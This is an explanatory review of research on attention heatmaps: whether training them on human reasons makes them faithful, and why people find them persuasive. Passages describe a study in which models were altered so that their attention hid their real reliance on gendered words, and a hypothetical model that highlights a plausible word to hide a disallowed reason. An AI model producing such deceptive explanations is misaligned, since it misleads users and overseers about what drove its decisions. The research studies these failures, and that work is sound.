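More human-like heatmaps might even make mistakes harder to notice. When both classifiers were wrong, the trained one tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences supporting the correct one, which could alert a reader to the error. Strout and colleagues caution that they had too few cases to be sure. Going by the published accuracies, both classifiers were wrong on only about nine reviews. A similar concern is behind Ray and colleagues' automatic score, which rewards resemblance to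 human attention only when the model is right.

Training attention on human reasons can sometimes also make it more faithful. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a recurrent network to judge relationships such as whether one thing is good or bad for another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", ordinary attention focused on "Medicare", while attention trained on human reasons focused on "hurt".

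The researchers found the word in each sentence whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then checked its rank by attention weight. On sentences the model classified correctly, that word's average rank improved from about eighth to second. Just 100 annotated examples produced almost all of this improvement.

On a second collection of sentences, about people's attitudes, training instead made the highlights more convincing without making them faithful to the prediction. Crowdworkers preferred the trained attention by 34.7% to 18.0%, with the rest tied, but it ranked the most influential word only about 17th. By another measure, the trained weights were a worse guide to that word than a random ranking. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations were too long, since people had marked phrases such as "dissatisfaction over" when the model may not have needed "over".

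Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found a similar problem with gradient-based maps for images. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the type of clothing. They trained networks to concentrate their gradient maps on the clothing. The best method increased the share of importance inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcuts no longer matched the clothing, methods of this kind raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

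Training the network on pictures of the clothing alone worked better, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This changed both the map and the evidence available to the network. It worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, and less well when the shortcut was a colour cast over the whole image.

The researchers didn't show the maps to users, but their results suggest that such training could remove the most consistent benefit of heatmaps, revealing shortcuts. If the highlight moves to an animal while the model still relies on the snow behind it, the map will look better but no longer show the user the shortcut. A developer who trains maps this way can check for the problem as Dembinsky and colleagues did, by testing the model separately on images with only the object and images with only the shortcut.

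## Why do people find heatmaps convincing?

Not everyone finds heatmaps convincing. When people do, the best-supported reason is that the heatmap highlights what they would have picked out themselves. Researchers have suggested three other reasons: people read the highlights as a justification, any explanation raises trust, and people overestimate how well they understand the model. Most of the evidence for all four reasons comes from experiments that showed participants something other than attention heatmaps.

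A heatmap can convince someone that the model used the highlighted parts, or that the model's answer is right. Someone can believe the first without the second. For example, if a heatmap highlights the snow behind a dog that the model labelled "wolf", a person can believe that the model used the snow and still reject the label.

### Do heatmaps persuade people at all?

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues had four radiologists judge whether 200 breast lesions were benign or malignant. All the lesions were in BI-RADS 4, a category for suspicious findings. The radiologists judged each image without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the model's answer and confidence as well. The heatmap came from occlusion, not from attention weights.

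| | Malignant lesions identified | Benign lesions identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Heatmap | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Heatmap, answer and confidence | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The heatmap alone made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.839), and any effect was evidently small. The figures in its row don't quite fit together, since the first two imply an accuracy of about 76.5%. But 55% of the changes radiologists made because of the heatmap alone were wrong, which implies a slight fall.

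Three of the four radiologists nevertheless valued the heatmap as a check on the model's quality. They said they changed their diagnosis when the model was 70–80% confident and the heatmap looked plausible. But the same paper reports that the heatmap was "deemed least useful" of the aids. The radiologists at first found it unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the edges of a lesion, while they looked for features such as asymmetry. They grew more comfortable with it during the study.

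Jungmann and colleagues also looked for personality traits that make people easier to persuade. Radiologists who scored higher on neuroticism changed their diagnoses more often, with a correlation of 0.98. This is very weak evidence, because there were only four radiologists and ten such correlations.

Other users liked heatmaps less. The medical experts who classified research articles gave attention highlights low ratings, and Akula and Zhu's participants gave low ratings to other kinds of heatmap. Results are also mixed on whether heatmaps make people agree with a model more often. In the toxic-comment experiment, people who saw the model's prediction agreed with it no more often when they also saw attention highlights. The radiologists who searched for lung lesions followed more of the model's predictions, both right and wrong, when they saw a heatmap, but that heatmap did not show attention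 weights.

The evidence for the four explanations is uneven too. Researchers have tested whether empty explanations persuade people by measuring trust. Two other explanations are that people compare a heatmap with their own reasons and that they overestimate their understanding. The main studies of these measured predictions and comprehension rather than trust, so their link to persuasion is an assumption. The idea that people read highlights as a justification comes mainly from theory.

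### Highlights that hid the use of gender

One small experiment did use real attention weights and asked people what they believed about the model. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), three graduate students read short biographies along with a model's prediction of whether each person was a physician or a surgeon. For each of 50 predictions per model, they said whether they thought the person's gender had influenced it. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the attention highlights captured what drove the model's predictions.

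All three models in the experiment used gendered words such as "Ms." and were right about 96% of the time. The first had ordinary attention weights. The researchers had altered the second so that gendered words got almost no weight, although the model still used them. The third usually put nearly all the weight on a single uninformative word.

| Highlights | Predictions that people thought gender had influenced | Average rating of the highlights |
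|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Almost no weight on gendered words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Nearly all weight on an uninformative word | 0% | 1.00 |

The three students agreed with each other almost perfectly. They probably all answered "yes" whenever a gendered word was dark. That rule works only if the heatmap is faithful, and it failed completely with the altered weights.

The experiment doesn't show how often people should have answered "yes". A model of the same design that had no access to the gendered words was still right 93.3% of the time, so gender may have determined far fewer than 66% of the predictions. Also, answering "no" meant having "no reason to suspect" an influence, which was fair for someone who saw only the altered highlights.

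Each of the three students rated each model's highlights once, so the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 is a single point from one student. The 1.00 is more informative, because all three gave the lowest possible rating. They believed misleading highlights on sensible words like "medicine", but not highlights that made no sense to them.

### Comparing the heatmap with one's own reasons

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. They propose that people expect an AI to give the same answer they would, and revise that expectation by comparing the heatmap with the one they would have drawn.

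Suppose a photograph shows a pie decorated with lemon slices, and a person has to guess whether a model labelled it "pie" or "lemon". The theory has four steps.

1. Before seeing a heatmap, the person expects the model to give the answer that they would give. Say that they think "pie" is 75% likely, so the odds of "lemon" are 1 to 3.
2. The person imagines which part of the picture they would mark to justify each label: the whole pie for "pie" and the slices for "lemon".
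3. They compare the model's heatmap with both imagined maps. The theory measures similarity by multiplying two maps pixel by pixel, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of the two maps (treating each map as a long list of numbers). The result is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for maps that don't overlap. If the heatmap highlights one slice, its similarity might be 0.3 for "pie" and 0.8 for "lemon".
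4. They revise the odds using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The likelihood of the heatmap under each label falls exponentially as it becomes less similar to the imagined map. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how people generalise from one thing to another.

With two possible labels, A and B, the theory reduces to:

odds of A after = odds of A before × e^(λ × (similarity to A's map − similarity to B's map))

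The number λ sets how strongly people react to the heatmap. If λ is 4, the odds of "lemon" in the example rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 1:3 to about 2.5:1. The person now thinks "lemon" is about 71% likely.

The formula also suggests why heatmaps fail when two labels depend on the same part of a picture. A person would mark the bird to justify either "bee-eater" or "lorikeet". The two similarities are then equal, so the exponent is zero and the odds don't change. Someone who expected the model to give the right answer will still expect that, even when the model is wrong. Ray and colleagues found that attention heatmaps often look relevant even for wrong answers, which would have the same effect.

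Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 30 that an image classifier had labelled correctly and 59 that it had labelled wrongly. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. The researchers used the answers of 41 people who saw no heatmaps to set the starting odds for each photograph. For the imagined maps, they had other people draw around the regions that mattered for each label. They used the theory to predict the answers of another 46 people, who saw heatmaps. The heatmaps came from hiding random parts of each photograph and recording the effect on the classifier, not from attention weights.

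Without heatmaps, people expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time, far more often than it was. Heatmaps helped them notice its mistakes, though people still missed more than half. When the classifier was wrong, they predicted its answer in about 33% of cases without a heatmap and 47% with one. When it was right, they predicted its answer in about 86% of cases without a heatmap and 83% with one. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the heatmap.

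The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often people correctly predicted the classifier's output on each photograph. This is less impressive than it sounds because the theory starts from the control group's answers, which already show which photographs are hard. Yang and colleagues also hadn't included this correlation in their preregistered analysis plan.

The researchers had also planned a better test, which is how much the theory improves on using the control group's answers alone. The published figures imply that the control group's answers differed from the heatmap group's by about 19 percentage points on a typical photograph, while the full theory's predictions differed by about 15. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.006), and part of the remaining error is chance variation between small groups. So comparing a heatmap with their own reasons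 appears to explain a moderate part of how people respond to it.

The 73% figure is weaker evidence that people project their own beliefs onto the AI. Most people can name the object in such photographs, so their own answer is usually correct. Participants might have expected the classifier to be right because they thought it was good. Testing photographs that people often misidentify would separate the two explanations.

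Participants in this experiment never learned the classifier's answer, so they could not have been persuaded that it was right. The theory explains persuasion only if people also become more confident in a model's answer when the model seems to have used their own reasons. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Wrong labels and puzzling words

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023), 163 people saw pictures that a model had labeled and rated whether each label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All 24 labels were wrong, apart from some attention checks. Each picture came with a similar training image with the same label. In half of the cases, a box also marked an important region in both pictures. The boxes came from CAM, not from attention weights.

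The example above is based on one of the pictures, a pie with lemon on it that the model had labelled "lemon". On four such ambiguous pictures, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. If the difference is real, the boxes made wrong labels look slightly more acceptable, as one would expect if the boxes marked what people would mark themselves.

The evidence is weak, however. Kenny and colleagues divided the pictures into two sets and picked out the ambiguous ones only after seeing the ratings. They report the effect in only one set. The p-value of 0.036 is also one-tailed, meaning it counts only differences in the expected direction, and the usual two-tailed value would be about 0.07. Accepting "lemon" for a picture that contains a lemon is also a minor mistake.

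Conversely, a highlight can look wrong but reflect a real pattern. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied such words in product reviews. A simple linear classifier had learned to associate "problems" with positive reviews, because satisfied customers write "no more problems", and "fit" with negative ones, because people mention fit mainly when a product doesn't fit.

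The 300 participants saw these words one at a time, not highlighted in a text. They guessed whether each word suggested a positive or a negative review, and said whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. Without help, they guessed correctly half the time, no better than chance. They guessed correctly and also accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of their answers.

Some participants also saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. They accepted the classifier's use of the word significantly more often than people without the chart, but didn't rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. They were also no better at describing situations in which a reviewer might use the word that way. Ratings improved when the chart came with example reviews or typical phrases such as "5 minutes to install". People can evidently accept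 that a word matters without finding the explanation convincing, and they find it more convincing when it gives a reason they can follow.

This fits the idea that people compare a model's reasons with their own, and it shows that the comparison can change when an example gives them a reason they hadn't thought of. Attention heatmaps don't provide such examples, so a highlighted word that looks wrong will probably keep looking wrong even when the model is right to use it.

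### Reading highlights as a justification

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people read a model's highlights as they would a colleague's underlining, assuming there was a purpose behind it. They distinguish the steps that led to a decision from social attribution, their term for the beliefs and goals that an observer reads into those steps. The idea goes back to a 1944 experiment in which people described moving geometric shapes as if the shapes had feelings and intentions.

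A reader might read highlights as a summary and assume the model first picked out the important words, then decided from those words alone. Or the reader might read them as evidence and assume the model decided first, then picked out words that support the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that hard attention guarantees neither process, even though the model makes its final prediction only from the selected words.

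In one of their invented examples, a film review mentions the history of Iran and says that the reviewer was "only disappointed" by the film's length. Suppose the part of the model that selects words learns to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but also learns from human annotators to avoid giving that as a reason. It could select "disappointed" whenever "Iran" appears, and the rest of the model would then predict "negative". The reader sees a reasonable justification, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

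Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether real hard-attention models might pass on information in ways that readers wouldn't expect. They trained a separate network to guess a model's label from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the network was right 69% of the time for one type of model and 54% for another. The highlights therefore contained a signal that readers wouldn't think to look for, though this doesn't prove that the models used the positions.

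Ordinary attention doesn't match readers' expectations either. Information from words with low weights still reaches the rest of the model, so the dark words don't summarize everything it used. They also aren't selected to support a prediction the model has already made.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to making highlights plausible for its own sake. Users want to understand a decision, but a plausible highlight tends to persuade them that the decision is correct. In the procedure Jacovi and Goldberg propose, the model decides from the full text, a second component selects some words, and the model must reach the same decision from those words alone. Readers would then be right to treat the highlights as evidence, but they could still be misled, since a wrong answer can have evidence that looks good.

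Jacovi and Goldberg didn't test this account on readers, but scattered remarks from other studies support it. One of the legal editors said she trusted the system more because the highlights showed it had looked at the whole case. One of the radiologists in Jungmann and colleagues' study praised the computer with "well done" and scolded it with "we really disagree on this one". But people also talk to cars and printers without believing that the machines have reasons for what they do, and the radiologist was reacting to the model's answers at least as much as to its heatmaps.

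### Can an empty explanation raise trust?

In a well-known psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if it was the empty reason "because I have to make copies". If people react to AI in the same way, a heatmap might persuade them merely because it is an explanation, whatever it highlights.

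Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with 30 people and a mock-up of a nutrition app. Participants used it to plan meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. There were three groups of ten: one got no explanations, another got real ones describing how the app calculated calories and its level of certainty, and the third got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

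| Explanations | Chose the salad | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empty | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests because the groups were so small. By a standard exact test, the difference in trust between participants given no explanation and those given empty explanations is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005), but the difference in how many chose the salad could well be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

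The "empty" explanation of the meals still contained a promise that people would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who then chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise more than to the mere presence of a reason.

Several results suggest that a bad explanation can be worse than none, or at least lower people's opinion of a system:

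- In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.
- Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, studied how trust depends on a classifier's accuracy and the truthfulness of its explanations. In a thesis on the same question, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust, and that meaningful ones don't make people trust a bad classifier.
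- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none.

The students in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* also gave the lowest possible rating to highlights on uninformative words. People may find it easier to fault a heatmap than an empty sentence. Anyone can see that "the" is a strange word to emphasise, but few people would dispute a statement that an algorithm needs their details. If empty explanations do raise trust, heatmaps probably have this effect only when readers see nothing wrong with the highlighted words.

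The results of Spillner and colleagues are harder to fit into any simple account, because their explanations were plausible, yet participants tended to go with their own intuition about the songs. An explanation may persuade people less when they already have an opinion, or it may give them something specific to disagree with.

### Feeling that one understands

Many people think they understand how a zip or a toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A heatmap could produce the same illusion, since it takes seconds to read and seems to show how the model reached its answer.

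Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in a moderated study with 40 people and an online study with 107 crowdworkers. Participants without technical training used explanations of single predictions to work out how a model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. The explanations were SHAP scores shown in a spreadsheet-like display, not a heatmap.

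In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed that people can read too much into a correct explanation. They gave 200 people four explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a disease. One was a bar chart of how important each measurement, such as blood glucose, was to the model overall. Participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation" to one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't.

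With the bar chart, 68% judged the first kind of statement correctly. But many thought the chart could also show whether the second kind was true, such as whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The published analysis implies that only about 20% correctly answered "cannot infer". Bars show how much a measurement matters, not whether it raises or lowers the risk. An attention heatmap can lead people to make the same mistake, because attention weights don't show direction either.

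People who misread the bar chart in this way were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits. Participants found the bar chart easier to understand than the model's full structure or a description of what would have changed the prediction. Xuan and colleagues conclude that people can easily over-interpret explanations that are simple to read.

The test's design may explain part of the result. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to half the questions, but participants chose it less than a quarter of the time. In most tests, questions about a chart can be answered from the chart, so participants may have guessed "true" or "false" because they thought they were supposed to pick one.

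Overestimating one's understanding of a model also does not necessarily lead to trusting it. Someone who wrongly believes that they understand a model could instead be too confident that it is bad. The illusion would explain why people say that heatmaps are clear and useful even when their predictions don't improve, but explaining why they accept wrong answers also requires one of the other accounts. For example, the heatmap may match a person's own reasons, and the person may then assume that the model reasoned as they would have in every other respect.

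### An experiment to separate the explanations

The four explanations lead to different predictions, so a single experiment could test them all. Participants would see a model's answers to questions about short texts, along with attention heatmaps, and accept or reject each answer. Beforehand, other people would mark the words they would give as reasons for each possible answer. The researchers would then choose texts so that heatmaps matching these reasons were equally common for right and wrong answers. Otherwise, participants could do well by trusting plausible heatmaps, and the researchers couldn't tell persuasion from good judgement.

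| What the researchers vary | Explanation under test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the heatmap matches the words people marked | People compare it with their own reasons | They accept more answers when it matches |
| Whether a caption calls the dark words "the AI's reasons" or "numbers from an intermediate step" | People read highlights as a justification | They accept more answers with the first caption, for the same heatmaps |
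| Whether people see no heatmap or one with every word in the same pale shade | Any explanation raises trust | They accept more answers with the uniform heatmap |
| Whether people first write down how the model reaches its answers | People overestimate their understanding | They rate their understanding lower and accept fewer answers after writing |

A uniform heatmap is the closest equivalent to an empty sentence, because it gives every word the same weight and so highlights no odd choice of words for a reader to dispute. Participants who don't write about the model should spend the same amount of time writing about something else, since a pause alone might make anyone more careful.

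The most important measure is how often people accept wrong answers. If that rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study comparing two groups needs about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Testing whether a matching heatmap is more persuasive would take fewer people, because each participant can see both matching and non-matching heatmaps.

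Combining the conditions would also show whether the explanations are alternatives or parts of the same explanation. If matching heatmaps persuade people only when the caption calls the dark words reasons, then people compare the heatmap with their own reasons because they take it for a justification. A more accurate caption might then be enough to make them less credulous. If matching heatmaps persuade people equally under either caption, changing the caption won't help, and designers would have to warn users in some other way that a sensible-looking heatmap can accompany a wrong answer.
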